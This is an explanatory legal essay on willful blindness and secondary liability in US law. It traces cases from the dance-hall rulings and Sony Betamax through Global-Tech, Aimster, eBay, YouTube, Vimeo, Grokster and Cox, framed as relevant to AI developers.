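# Willful blindness in platform liability cases and what it means for AI developers

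## Liability for what users do, and the meaning of willful blindness

In United States law, a person is willfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Courts often treat such a person as knowing the fact. The idea comes from criminal law, where it stops defendants from escaping a charge of "knowing" wrongdoing by deliberately staying ignorant. Owners of copyrights, trademarks and patents have since used it against companies whose customers infringe. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which some people use unlawfully, now face the same question as those companies about how much a business can know, or avoid knowing, about its users before it is liable for what they do.

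The law here is American and mostly federal. A U.S. Supreme Court ruling binds every federal court. The regional courts of appeals below it are called circuits, and a circuit's ruling binds only the federal courts in its region. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, can therefore interpret a copyright rule differently from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, until the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement. Patent appeals instead go to one specialist court, the Federal Circuit, wherever the case began.

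### The band, the dance hall and the landlord

Suppose the owner of a dance hall hires a band, and the band plays copyrighted songs without a license. The band is the direct infringer and is liable whether or not it knew the songs were under copyright. Any liability the owner has is secondary, meaning legal responsibility for a wrong someone else committed.

Copyright law has two forms of liability for infringement by others. Vicarious liability applies to people who profit directly from infringement they had the right and ability to supervise, even if they did not know about it. Contributory liability applies to people who help or encourage infringement with a culpable state of mind, such as a venue owner who gives a bandleader a list of songs the owner knows are unlicensed. Courts have long disagreed about which states of mind are culpable enough, but in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony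 Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that mere knowledge is not.

Evans (1929), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Dreamland Ball Room v. Shapiro, Bernstein & Co.*, ruled against dance hall owners who had hired an orchestra at $37 a night. The owners argued that they had no say in the music and did not know that "Mississippi Mud" and two other numbers were under copyright. Evans held them liable because the orchestra played for their profit, even though it was an independent contractor. They owed $250 in damages and $100 in attorneys' fees in each of three suits. In a 1977 case about a racetrack, which FindLaw reproduces, the First Circuit explained that a proprietor could otherwise "reap the benefits of countless violations" by the musicians it hired.

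In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), Justice John Paul Stevens contrasted the dance-hall cases with cases in which courts declined to hold landlords liable. Those landlords had leased premises to an infringer for a fixed rent and taken no part in the infringement. A case between these two kinds involved a chain of 23 stores that let an outside company run its record departments and took 10 or 12 percent of the receipts. When the records turned out to be bootlegs, the Second Circuit held the chain liable because it had the power to police the company and took a share of the receipts.

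Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, a case about a file-swapping service, gave the practical reason for suing the hall when the band did the infringing. Bands are hard to find and may have no money, while the hall is easy to find and can prevent the infringement. The imbalance is far greater online. The service had an estimated two to three million users, and Posner quoted a law professor who called suing them individually "a teaspoon solution to an ocean problem." A single order against the service reaches every user, including those using it lawfully, which was the difficulty the Supreme Court had faced in 1984.

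### The video recorder

Sony's Betamax was a home video recorder. Its built-in tuner let a household record one channel while watching another, and its timer let it record when nobody was home. Viewers could pause the recording to leave out commercials, or fast-forward through them later. Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued in 1976 because Betamax owners were copying their programs. They sought damages from Sony and an order against making and selling the machine. They sought nothing from the users, and the one user they named as a defendant was a client of their own law firm.

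Both sides surveyed owners and found that most used the machine chiefly for "time-shifting", which means recording a program to watch once later and then erasing it. In the studios' own survey, 75.4 percent of owners recorded for that purpose half or most of the time. A substantial number also kept libraries of tapes.

Sony won by five votes to four. Stevens took the rule from patent law, which allows the sale of a "staple article of commerce" with substantial lawful uses even though some buyers will infringe with it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the product is widely used for legitimate purposes, or even "merely capable of substantial noninfringing uses." Stevens did not decide how much lawful use is enough, because time-shifting met the standard however it was read. Many copyright owners did not object to it, as representatives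 of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified, and two studios with well under a tenth of the programming could not block it for everyone else. Even where an owner did object, time-shifting at home was fair use, which is copying the law permits without consent.

The majority worried that liability would give copyright owners effective control over a machine their copyrights did not cover, and that this would harm people who used it lawfully.

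The studios' case rested on the fact that Sony must have realized some buyers would infringe. They relied on constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who ought to have known. Stevens found no precedent in copyright law for liability on that basis, and he pointed out that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale. In a footnote, he declined to apply the trademark rule, under which a supplier may be liable if it keeps supplying a merchant it knows is mislabeling goods. He observed that Sony would have escaped liability even under that rule, because it did not supply identified people it knew were infringing.

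A company that runs a service stays in contact with its users after the sale, unlike one that only sells a product. It therefore often has the means to learn what users are doing, but it can also deliberately avoid finding out.

### From negligence to intent

Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The definitions of the three least blameworthy states below follow the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), which drew in part on the Model Penal Code, an influential template for criminal statutes.

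| State of mind | Meaning | The dance-hall owner |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Should have known of a substantial, unjustified risk, but did not | Never wonders about licenses, though a careful owner would |
| Recklessness | Knows of a substantial, unjustified risk and goes ahead | Has heard that the band sometimes skips licenses, and books it anyway |
| Willful blindness | Believes the fact highly probable and acts to avoid confirming it | Is all but sure the songs are unlicensed, and tells the bandleader never to show him the set list |
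| Actual knowledge | Knows the fact | Has read the set list and knows that nobody licensed the songs |
| Intent | Means the infringement to happen | Asks for the unlicensed songs because they fill the floor |

Constructive knowledge ranks near the bottom of this scale of culpability, beside negligence, because both depend on what a person should have known. Willful blindness ranks much higher because it depends on what the defendant actually believed and did. A defendant who simply failed to understand the facts was not willfully blind, even if those facts were obvious to everyone else.

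### The copied deep fryer

The Supreme Court set the modern definition of willful blindness in a patent case about a deep fryer. SEB, a French manufacturer, held a U.S. patent on a fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether selling the design would infringe any patents, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying the fryer did not infringe any of the patents he had found. Sunbeam sold the copies in the United States, undercutting SEB.

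SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe. Pentalpha argued that it did not know of the patent until April 1998, when it heard that SEB had sued Sunbeam. A jury found for SEB and the Federal Circuit agreed, reasoning that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that a patent existed.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, thought that test too loose. Inducing patent infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe, and a known risk met with indifference does not amount to knowledge. Willful blindness does, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave it two requirements:

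1. The defendant personally believed the fact to be highly probable. It is not enough that a reasonable person would have believed it.
2. The defendant took deliberate steps to keep from finding out.

Pentalpha lost under the stricter test too. Several facts suggested it believed SEB's fryer was probably patented. The company had researched the market, SEB's sales were growing, and Pentalpha thought the technology good enough to copy almost entirely. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on numerous U.S. patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no U.S. patent markings, so he could infer little from the lack of markings on a fryer bought in Hong Kong. As evidence that Pentalpha had avoided learning of the patent, the justices gave most weight to its failure to tell its lawyer about SEB's design. They could see no motive for withholding this except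 to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability." When asked whether the lawyer would have done better had he known of the design, Sham replied only that a patent search is not an "easy job."

The Court's application of the test carries less authority than the test itself. The trial judge had not instructed the jury on the new standard, and the justices asked only whether the evidence, read in SEB's favor, could support the verdict. Pentalpha's ignorance was also narrow. It knew its customers were selling fryers in America, but had avoided learning whether one product, which it had copied, was under patent. Pentalpha argued that blindness to the customers' acts themselves should not be enough, and Alito left the point undecided because the outcome did not depend on it. With an online platform, the doubt is usually about the users' acts.

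The requirement of knowledge remains in patent law. The Supreme Court restated it in June 2026 in a dispute over a generic drug, adding that the inducer must also take active steps to encourage infringement, according to Schwabe's *Hikma Pharms USA Inc. v. Amarin Pharma, Inc.* (2026), a law firm's summary. The two-part definition has traveled further. The Second Circuit used much the same formula in a copyright case in 2012, as Finlay-Hunt recounts in *Who's Leading the Blind?*

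### Three storage companies

Three imaginary companies that rent out online storage show where the definition bites.

At one of the companies, nobody has ever considered that customers might store pirated films. A court might call this company negligent, but it is not willfully blind, because it has no belief about the matter and so does not meet the first requirement.

The staff of another company have read complaints and noticed some suspicious folder names. They think piracy is highly likely, but they carry on as before without opening a folder. They have the belief that willful blindness requires, but a deliberate act of avoidance is hard to find. SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, summarizes *Global-Tech* as holding that knowing of a chance of infringement and paying no attention to it is not enough. Inaction is still the hardest case to classify. Alito supported his two requirements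 with several appeals-court rulings, including one from the Eighth Circuit that found ignorance deliberate where a defendant had facts pointing strongly to crime and "intentionally failed to investigate." A plaintiff will describe the company's inaction as a decision not to look. The better reading of *Global-Tech* favors the company, since Alito faulted the Federal Circuit for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge.

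A company's managers might hold the same suspicion and respond by deleting the access logs and switching off the tool that would identify known films. If they did so to avoid finding out, both requirements are met. But companies also delete logs to save money or to protect customers' privacy. Posner likewise did not regard encryption as a sign of guilt in itself. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence of why the company acted, beyond the deletion itself, and an internal message may be enough.

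### Equal fault, and the objection

Courts have defended the doctrine mainly on the moral ground that a person who hides from the truth is as much to blame as one who knows it. As early as 1882, a federal trial judge told a jury that nobody may close his eyes to all sources of information and then plead that he saw nothing. In 1899, the Supreme Court applied a similar idea to bank officers who purposely avoided learning whether the account held any money when they certified checks. A Seventh Circuit opinion that Posner quoted was more careful, allowing that knowing and not wanting to know may be different states of mind but are "the same degree of fault." Some judges go further and say that anyone who knows enough to avoid the proof already knows the truth.

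Justice Anthony Kennedy, the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*, accepted neither argument. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. He argued that a person can think it highly probable that a device infringes, yet conclude that it does not, and so not know that it does. (The Model Penal Code makes an exception for someone who actually believes that the fact does not exist. Alito's two requirements do not state this exception.) Kennedy also doubted that the willfully blind are always as much at fault as those who know. He asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the stand is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the perjury, and suggested that the answer may depend on the reasons for staying ignorant. He added that the purpose of patent law is to promote useful invention, not to exact retribution.

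The majority replied briefly that it could not see why promoting invention should require protecting people who encourage infringement and take deliberate steps to remain ignorant of the rights they are probably violating.

Kennedy describes the mental state more accurately. Alito wrote only that a willfully blind defendant "can almost be said" to have known. Although the doctrine has a long history, the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) identified the ruling as the first in which the Supreme Court accepted willful blindness as a substitute for actual knowledge. But the two sides differ less in practice than in principle. Kennedy would have allowed juries to infer actual knowledge from the same evidence, including a defendant's efforts to avoid confirming what he already had good reason to believe, and he did not think that knowledge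 requires certainty. Under his approach, a jury might well have found against Pentalpha, and the only defendant to benefit would be one who truly never made up his mind about the facts.

Neither opinion equates willful blindness with intent. A hall owner who refuses to look at the set list may not care what the band plays, as long as people come. Proof that he refused to look is therefore not proof that he wanted the band to infringe copyright.

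## When courts treated avoiding knowledge as knowledge

Before *Cox*, a copyright owner did not usually have to prove that a company wanted its users to infringe. Knowing about the infringement could be enough, so courts had to decide when to treat a company that had avoided knowing as if it knew. They looked at what the company suspected and what it did to avoid learning more. They disagreed most about how specific the avoided knowledge had to be. A file-swapping service lost in 2003 because its owner must have suspected that his users in general were infringing. In later cases, courts considered what marketplaces and video sites knew about particular listings and clips.

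### Encryption that hid the files from their operator

John Deep's service, Aimster, let people copy music from one another's computers. A user downloaded free software, registered under any name and marked a folder of files to share. To find a song, a user typed its name into a search box. Aimster's server then searched the computers of users who were online and directed a computer that had the song to send a copy. The server kept no copies, so Aimster was not a direct infringer. The software encrypted everything users sent one another, and Deep said this prevented him from knowing which songs they copied.

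The record companies obtained a preliminary injunction (an order that applies until trial) that shut the service down. On appeal, Deep relied on the Supreme Court's statement in the Betamax case that constructive knowledge is not enough. Posner replied that "willful blindness is knowledge" in copyright law, as it is elsewhere. He compared Deep with a drug trafficker who stayed away from deliveries, or pretended to be busy under the hood of his car, so that he could deny knowing about them. In Posner's view, Deep surely strongly suspected that his users, perhaps all of them, were infringing, and he used encryption to avoid finding out.

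Posner looked mainly at how much of the service's use was lawful and did not ask whether Deep suspected the copying of any particular song. He even thought the Ninth Circuit was wrong to suggest, in the earlier case against Napster, that actual knowledge of specific infringing uses is enough for liability.

This also explains why he tolerated encryption in other services. AOL was testing encrypted messaging at the time, and Posner accepted that privacy benefits society. He argued that encryption does not give immunity to a service that would otherwise be liable, so he still had to explain why Aimster would be.

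Judge Posner drew a comparison with the criminal law on accomplices. A shopkeeper who sells slinky dresses is not an accomplice to prostitution, even if he knows which of his customers are prostitutes. The owner of a massage parlor is an accomplice if he knows that his staff, who could give massages, sell only sex. Sony resembled the dress seller, but the evidence placed Aimster much closer to the massage parlor owner. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples of files to share, including music that the record companies had already complained about. Its only income came from Club Aimster, whose members paid $4.95 a month to download any of the 40 most popular songs, invariably under copyright, with a single click.

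This was enough for Posner to require Aimster to produce evidence of lawful use. He suggested five possible lawful uses himself, including new bands giving their songs away and a traveler downloading a copy of a CD he had left at home. Aimster produced no evidence that anyone had used the service lawfully, apart from Deep's unsupported declaration.

Posner added a cost test for services that do have lawful uses. If the infringing uses are substantial, the provider must show that eliminating or at least substantially reducing them would be disproportionately costly. Aimster also failed this test, because it offered no evidence that encryption which kept out even Aimster added important value to the service or saved significant cost.

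*Aimster* is the strongest example of a court using willful blindness against an online service, but the record was thin because there had been no trial. Posner inferred Deep's motive largely from the lack of any other explanation for the encryption. The tutorial and the club would have damaged Aimster's case even if Deep had been able to see every file. *Cox* has since cast doubt on the decision's reliance on knowledge.

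### Counterfeits among genuine goods

Tiffany, the jeweler, sued eBay in 2004 because sellers were selling counterfeit Tiffany silver on the site. It relied on the trademark rule from *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), which the Supreme Court had declined to apply to Sony. The rule covers a supplier that intentionally induces infringement or continues to supply "one whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Tiffany based its claim on the second part.

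To show the scale of counterfeiting on eBay, Tiffany bought supposed Tiffany pieces there in 2004 and 2005 and judged 73.1 percent of the first batch and 75.5 percent of the second to be counterfeit. In *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. et al v. eBay Inc*, the trial judge, Sullivan (2008), ruled for eBay on every claim. He called the test purchases "methodologically flawed" and thought they showed little about the total share of counterfeits on the site at any given time. He still found that a significant portion of the Tiffany silver on the site was fake and that eBay knew this in a general way. He also found that sellers offered a substantial number of genuine pieces, so banning Tiffany jewelry would have ended a lawful secondhand trade.

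The Second Circuit upheld the ruling on trademark infringement in 2010. Judge Robert Sack's opinion emphasized the word "one" in the *Inwood* test. To be liable, a marketplace must have some "contemporary knowledge of which particular listings are infringing," and general knowledge that counterfeits are on sale is not enough. In its letters to eBay, Tiffany had not identified particular sellers. It had asked eBay to presume that anyone offering five or more Tiffany items was selling fakes, but both courts found no factual basis for that presumption.

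Sack then considered willful blindness. He thought a court might well have charged eBay with knowledge if the company had reason to suspect counterfeiting and had intentionally shielded itself from discovering the listings or the sellers. He took his definition from a Seventh Circuit case about a flea market, which required a person to suspect wrongdoing and "deliberately fail to investigate." That test is easier to satisfy than the one the Supreme Court adopted in *Global-Tech* a year after Sack's opinion, because a person can fail to investigate without taking any active step.

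eBay was not willfully blind even under the easier definition. It never saw the jewelry, and users posted more than six million new listings a day, but it spent as much as $20 million a year on trust and safety. More than 200 employees worked only on infringement, and a "fraud engine" searched listings automatically, using about 90 keywords specific to Tiffany. When a rights owner reported a listing, eBay removed it within 24 hours, and usually within 12. It never refused to remove a listing that Tiffany reported. According to Stanford CIS (2008), the law school's Center for Internet and Society, Sullivan also reasoned that a broader definition of willful blindness would turn *Inwood* into a test of general knowledge.

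Because eBay had searched so hard for counterfeits, the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a marketplace that had never built a fraud engine. General knowledge did matter to Tiffany's false advertising claim, since an advertisement can mislead buyers whether or not the advertiser knows which items are counterfeit. eBay had advertised Tiffany goods while knowing that many were fake, and Sack sent that claim back to Sullivan.

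### The safe harbor for hosts

Congress had already addressed the problem for copyright in 1998. Section 512(c) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a company from damages for infringing material it stores at a user's direction. If the company loses this protection, the copyright owner still has to prove infringement to hold it liable.

To qualify, a host must adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of terminating repeat infringers, accommodate the standard technical measures that owners use to identify their works, and name an agent to receive complaints. Aimster could not use any of the Act's safe harbors because, as Posner pointed out, it invited repeat infringers and then taught them to encrypt what they sent. A host that does qualify can still lose protection in several ways:

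- It has actual knowledge that material is infringing and does not remove it quickly.
- It has red flag knowledge, meaning that it is "aware of facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent," and does not remove the material quickly.
- It receives a valid takedown notice from the copyright owner and does not respond quickly.
- It has the right and ability to control the infringing activity and receives a financial benefit directly attributable to it.

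Under section 512(m), a host can keep the protection without monitoring its service or looking for signs of infringement. A copyright owner who accuses a host of willful blindness therefore has to show more than a decision not to look.

### What YouTube's founders knew

Viacom, a media conglomerate, sued YouTube and its new owner, Google, in 2007. The English Premier League and other rights owners filed a parallel suit. Together they complained of about 79,000 clips that appeared on the site between 2005 and 2008.

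The plaintiffs had strong evidence that YouTube had general knowledge of infringement. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of all streams contained copyrighted material. Credit Suisse, which advised Google, had estimated that more than 60 percent of YouTube's content was "premium" copyrighted material, and that only a tenth of that was authorized. The founders had also written to one another about particular clips. In July 2005, Chad Hurley wanted to reject some Bud Light commercials. Steve Chen asked to leave them up for another week or two, and Jawed Karim put all 28 back. In August, Hurley worried about a CNN clip of the space shuttle. Chen replied that YouTube could take it down if CNN noticed and sent a legal letter, and Karim agreed to keep it until the site was "bigger and better known."

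The trial judge, Louis Stanton, ruled for YouTube in 2010 because it had not known of specific infringements. On appeal, the copyright owners argued that red flag knowledge must require less specificity than actual knowledge, or Congress would have had no reason to list it separately. Writing for the Second Circuit in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc*, Cabranes (2012) rejected the argument. He held that both kinds of knowledge concern specific infringements, but that the test for actual knowledge is subjective and the test for red flag knowledge is objective. A host has actual knowledge if it in fact knew that a specific item infringed. It has red flag knowledge if it knew facts that would have made the infringement obvious to a reasonable person, even if it never drew that conclusion. According to IPWatchdog's commentary *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2016), the video host in that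 later case suggested that an upload consisting solely of an entire film, such as *The Big Chill*, would be a red flag.

The estimates therefore could not defeat the safe harbor by themselves, but the emails might, because Cabranes thought a jury could find from them that YouTube knew of specific infringing clips. He sent the case back because it was unclear whether the owners had sued over any of those clips.

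He also held that willful blindness still applies under the Act. Section 512(m) rules out a duty to search for infringement based on general awareness, but he reasoned that a ban on deliberate avoidance does not create such a duty. Under section 512(c), a copyright owner can use the doctrine only to show knowledge of specific infringements.

YouTube won again in April 2013. In *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, Stanton (2013) asked both sides what YouTube had known about each clip. Viacom admitted that neither side had the evidence to assess each clip, but argued that YouTube should therefore lose because it had the burden of proving its safe harbor defense. Stanton called this argument "extravagant." Congress had made copyright owners responsible for identifying infringements, and he thought the arrangement worked. When Viacom reported some 100,000 videos in 2007, YouTube removed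 them by the next business day.

Stanton reasoned that a court applying willful blindness must not attribute more knowledge to a company than it would have gained by looking. In a March 2006 memo, Karim named well-known shows whose clips were still on the site, but he did not record which clips he had seen. Viacom's own evidence showed that YouTube then held more than 450 clips of those shows. To find the infringing ones, YouTube would have had to review them all, and section 512(m) excused it from doing so.

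The owners also accused YouTube of choosing to limit its monitoring. It had disabled a feature that let users flag videos for infringement and had declined to build automatic alerts for copyright owners. It used fingerprinting software, which recognizes copies of known works, only for companies that had agreed to license their content. Stanton discussed these decisions under the control condition rather than willful blindness, and held that they did not disqualify YouTube from the safe harbor, whatever its motive. The parties settled in 2014, according to Mass Law Blog's *Second Circuit Revisits DMCA “Red Flag” Safe Harbor, Building on YouTube Legacy* (2025), so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

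### How obvious a red flag must be

The Second Circuit then left red flag knowledge with very little scope in a long dispute between record companies and Vimeo, another video site. Vimeo screened uploads for pirated films but not for music, and some of its staff treated the subject as a joke. One answered a question about copyrighted music with "don't ask, don't tell" and a winking face, and another forwarded a user's question about it to colleagues with the comment "ignoring, but sharing."

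The companies argued that this was willful blindness. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*, Leval (2016) disagreed. He held that a host that chooses to check pictures does not have to check sound as well, and that it need not investigate when facts raise a suspicion of infringement but do not make it obvious. There were only a handful of emails, compared with millions of videos, and none related to the videos in the suit. Leval left open whether a host with a general policy of encouraging infringement could keep its protection.

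He also held that the infringement must be obvious to an ordinary person with no special knowledge of music or copyright law, and that the copyright owner has the burden of proof. Showing that an employee watched a video containing the whole of a famous song is not enough. The employee might have watched only a few seconds, not known the song, or had no idea whether the user had a license.

IPWatchdog objected that one of the videos was the official music video for a song by the rapper Mims, with a Capitol Records copyright notice. Such a notice is strong evidence that a work is under copyright, but it doesn't show who had permission to upload it, and companies do put their own material online. YouTube's homepage had featured two of the clips Viacom sued over. The creators of one had made it available on YouTube themselves, and an agent for the comedy group behind the other had asked YouTube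 to feature it.

*Capitol Records v. Vimeo* returned to the Second Circuit with 281 videos that Vimeo's staff had "liked," promoted or otherwise interacted with. In the 2025 decision, Leval required the record companies to show that three things were obvious to the employees: that the music was under copyright, that the user had no license, and that the use was not fair use. Vimeo did not contest the first. On licensing, the companies relied on a 2008 letter in which the record company EMI had demanded the removal of its music. Leval answered that EMI might have granted licenses afterwards, and some users said it had. On fair use, he pointed to a recent Supreme Court case about an Andy Warhol portrait, in which more than 40 professors had supported one side, about 18 had supported the other, and the justices had divided. Given that disagreement, he did not expect Vimeo's untrained staff to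 be able to tell whether a use was fair.

A host's employee can now watch a video, know that its music is under copyright and promote the video to users without giving the host red flag knowledge. Eric Goldman, a law professor, wrote in his blog post *512(c) Helps Vimeo Defeat the Record Labels. It Only Took 15 Years* that the red flag rule had caused "endless confusion" and that the Vimeo ruling might have added to it.

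In a 2016 case against the music service MP3tunes, however, the Second Circuit held that awareness that no Beatles songs were legally available online could support a finding of red flag knowledge. Someone who knows that every item in a category is unlicensed can identify the infringing items without further research.

The 2025 ruling also made the control condition hard to meet. Every host can remove videos, so Cabranes had required "something more" than that power, and Leval looked for "substantial influence" over what users post. In 2012, Vimeo's 74 employees could have promoted or demoted only a tiny fraction of the more than 15 million videos users uploaded that year.

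### Whether the rule rewards not looking

Tiffany had warned that eBay would have no incentive to root out counterfeits if it had to act only on listings that others reported. Coleman and Price make a similar criticism in *Summary and Analysis of Tiffany v. eBay*, an excerpt from their treatise. They think the rule may encourage companies to do "just enough, but not too much" about infringement that earns them money.

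Sack answered that cheated customers complain. In the last six weeks of 2004, 125 buyers told eBay that they had bought fake Tiffany items, and a marketplace that ignores such complaints risks losing its customers. He conceded in a footnote that eBay also earned fees from the counterfeits it failed to detect. His answer is weaker still for music and video, because someone who watches a pirated episode for free got what they wanted and has no reason to complain.

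Cabranes gave a better reply. The Act requires a host to remove "the material," and a host can remove only what it can identify. If general awareness triggered the duty, a host would know only that it had to take what Viacom called "commercially reasonable steps," and the surest way to comply would be to remove lawful material as well. Copyright owners answer that takedown notices achieve little, because users repost the material at once and others have already copied it. Leval thought that complaint was for Congress to address.

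Cabranes's reply explains why a host needs to know which item to remove, but it does not justify switching off a tool that would have identified that item. A user's flag points to a particular video. If YouTube disabled flagging to avoid such reports, it avoided specific knowledge, and Stanton's principle that a court should attribute to a company only what it would have learned does not rule out a finding of willful blindness. Viacom would still have had to show that users would have flagged the clips in its suit, which is difficult to prove when nobody was able to flag them.

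Outside the safe harbor, courts have sometimes considered how easily a company could have stopped infringement. Coleman and Price report that in a 2013 trademark case about Lens.com, the Tenth Circuit held that a company could be liable for not using an easy method of stopping infringement, even if it could not identify the infringer. Posner's cost test is similar. Both give a company a reason to find out what it could prevent cheaply, whereas section 512(m) lets a host leave the search for copyright infringement to the copyright owners.

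## Intent instead of knowledge: Grokster and Cox

Willful blindness, red flags and takedown notices all concern what a company knew or could have learned. A company can try to avoid liability under all three by building a product that keeps it from seeing what users do. Napster kept a central index of the files its users shared, and it lost in court. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, tried to avoid the same result by distributing software that didn't need a central index. Users' computers searched one another, so neither company could tell which files people copied or when.

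The design succeeded in the Ninth Circuit, which ruled for the companies because they had no actual knowledge of specific infringements. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a unanimous Supreme Court set that ruling aside. Justice David Souter based the decision on what the companies wanted people to do with the software, and did not consider whether they had deliberately kept themselves ignorant. He held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement. Clear statements or other affirmative steps can prove that intent.

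### The evidence against Grokster and StreamCast

In the opinion, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces, Souter described infringement on a "gigantic scale." A statistician working for the copyright owners found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on one network were copyrighted, and people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. The companies did not dispute that they knew its main use. Souter did not rest liability on that knowledge. He pointed to three kinds of evidence of an unlawful purpose:

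1. Both companies courted former Napster users. StreamCast drafted an advertisement that read "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?" Grokster put codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it.
2. Neither company tried to develop a filter or any other way to reduce infringement.
3. Both sold advertising that appeared while people used the software, so their revenue grew with use, and most of the use was infringing.

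Only the first kind of evidence can establish liability by itself. Souter wrote that the revenue evidence alone would not justify an inference of unlawful intent. In footnote 12, he added that without other evidence of intent, a court could not find a company liable for failing to prevent infringement if its product had substantial lawful uses.

Some of the evidence looked like willful blindness. StreamCast had turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of anyone it suspected of monitoring its networks. Grokster's founder answered emails from users who wanted help playing copyrighted films, and later claimed that he often had not read the emails fully. Souter treated the helpful replies as encouragement, whatever the founder had read, and did not need to decide what either company had avoided knowing.

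The justices sent the case back without a final finding of liability. They also left unclear whether knowledge remained a separate ground for contributory liability. The appeals courts assumed that it did and continued to apply the test from *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management*, a 1971 Second Circuit case. That test covers anyone who knows of infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it.

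### The billion-dollar verdict

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other copyright owners had a company called MarkMonitor trace illegal file sharing to particular internet connections. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years. Each notice identified a connection, which Cox could match to a subscriber's account but not to the person using it.

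Cox sent a warning after the second notice about an account, then suspended service in stages, and considered ending it after 13 notices. It terminated 32 subscribers for infringement during the period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also had messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and preferred to protect subscription revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified to it. The U.S. Supreme Court reported both sides' figures without deciding whose description was fairer.

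A Virginia jury held Cox liable for willfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 a work. In 2024, the Fourth Circuit threw out the award and the finding of vicarious liability, because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. It upheld the finding of contributory liability, reasoning that a supplier is culpable enough if it knows the recipient will use its product to infringe.

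That rule came from *BMG v. Cox* (2018), a music company's earlier suit against the same provider. The Fourth Circuit held that contributory liability required more than negligence, but that willful blindness was enough. A copyright owner could win by proving that Cox knew of specific infringements or had blinded itself to them, so a provider in that circuit could not protect itself by refusing to confirm what it strongly suspected.

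### Two ways to prove intent

On March 25, 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that the service is tailored to it. Cox had done nothing to encourage piracy, and internet access has many lawful uses. Thomas wrote that liability cannot rest only on a provider's knowledge of infringement and its failure to do enough about it.

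The precedents Thomas cited provide only limited support for this rule, which he presented as settled law. In the oldest, *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a film company lost after making an unauthorized film of *Ben-Hur* and advertising it for public showing. The remark Thomas quoted, that "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" is not enough, described earlier rulings about people who sold liquor. The passage he cited from the Betamax case concerned constructive knowledge, whereas Cox had received notices about particular accounts. Souter's statement in *Grokster* that "mere knowledge of infringing potential or of actual infringing uses" would not be enough is better support. But Souter was defining inducement, and he wrote in the same opinion that the Betamax case had not foreclosed other "rules of fault-based liability derived from the common law."

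Sony also relied on the safe harbor for internet access providers, which requires them to terminate repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances." Sony argued that Congress would have had little reason to offer this protection to companies that faced no liability. Thomas answered that the Act creates defenses and imposes no liability, and that under section 512(l) a provider's failure to qualify does not count against its other defenses.

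### Sotomayor's alternative

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to two categories. She would have considered the common-law rule on aiding and abetting, which requires that the defendant meant to help the wrongdoing succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge. Someone who gives a gun to a person they are certain will shoot somebody can be liable for the shooting even if they didn't want it to happen.

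She took the limits of this approach from two recent cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs sued social media companies over an ISIS attack, alleging that they knowingly hosted the group's content and that their algorithms promoted it. The claim failed because the companies had given ISIS no special treatment and their services were too remotely connected to the attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The justices had little doubt that the manufacturers knew of some illegal sales. But Mexico did not identify particular transactions or plausibly allege that the manufacturers knew which dealers were responsible.

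Sotomayor found the same gap in Sony's evidence. After three notices about a family's home, Cox might be substantially certain that someone would infringe there again, but it could not tell which family member it would be, or whether a neighbor had the Wi-Fi password. Other connections served smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own. She concluded that Cox was at most indifferent to infringement.

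Her approach would extend liability to a provider that knew more. She pointed out that under the majority's rule, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who explained that a competitor had cut him off after years of piracy. She warned that the safe harbor would become obsolete because internet providers no longer faced a realistic risk of liability. Cox's lawyer had conceded as much at the hearing.

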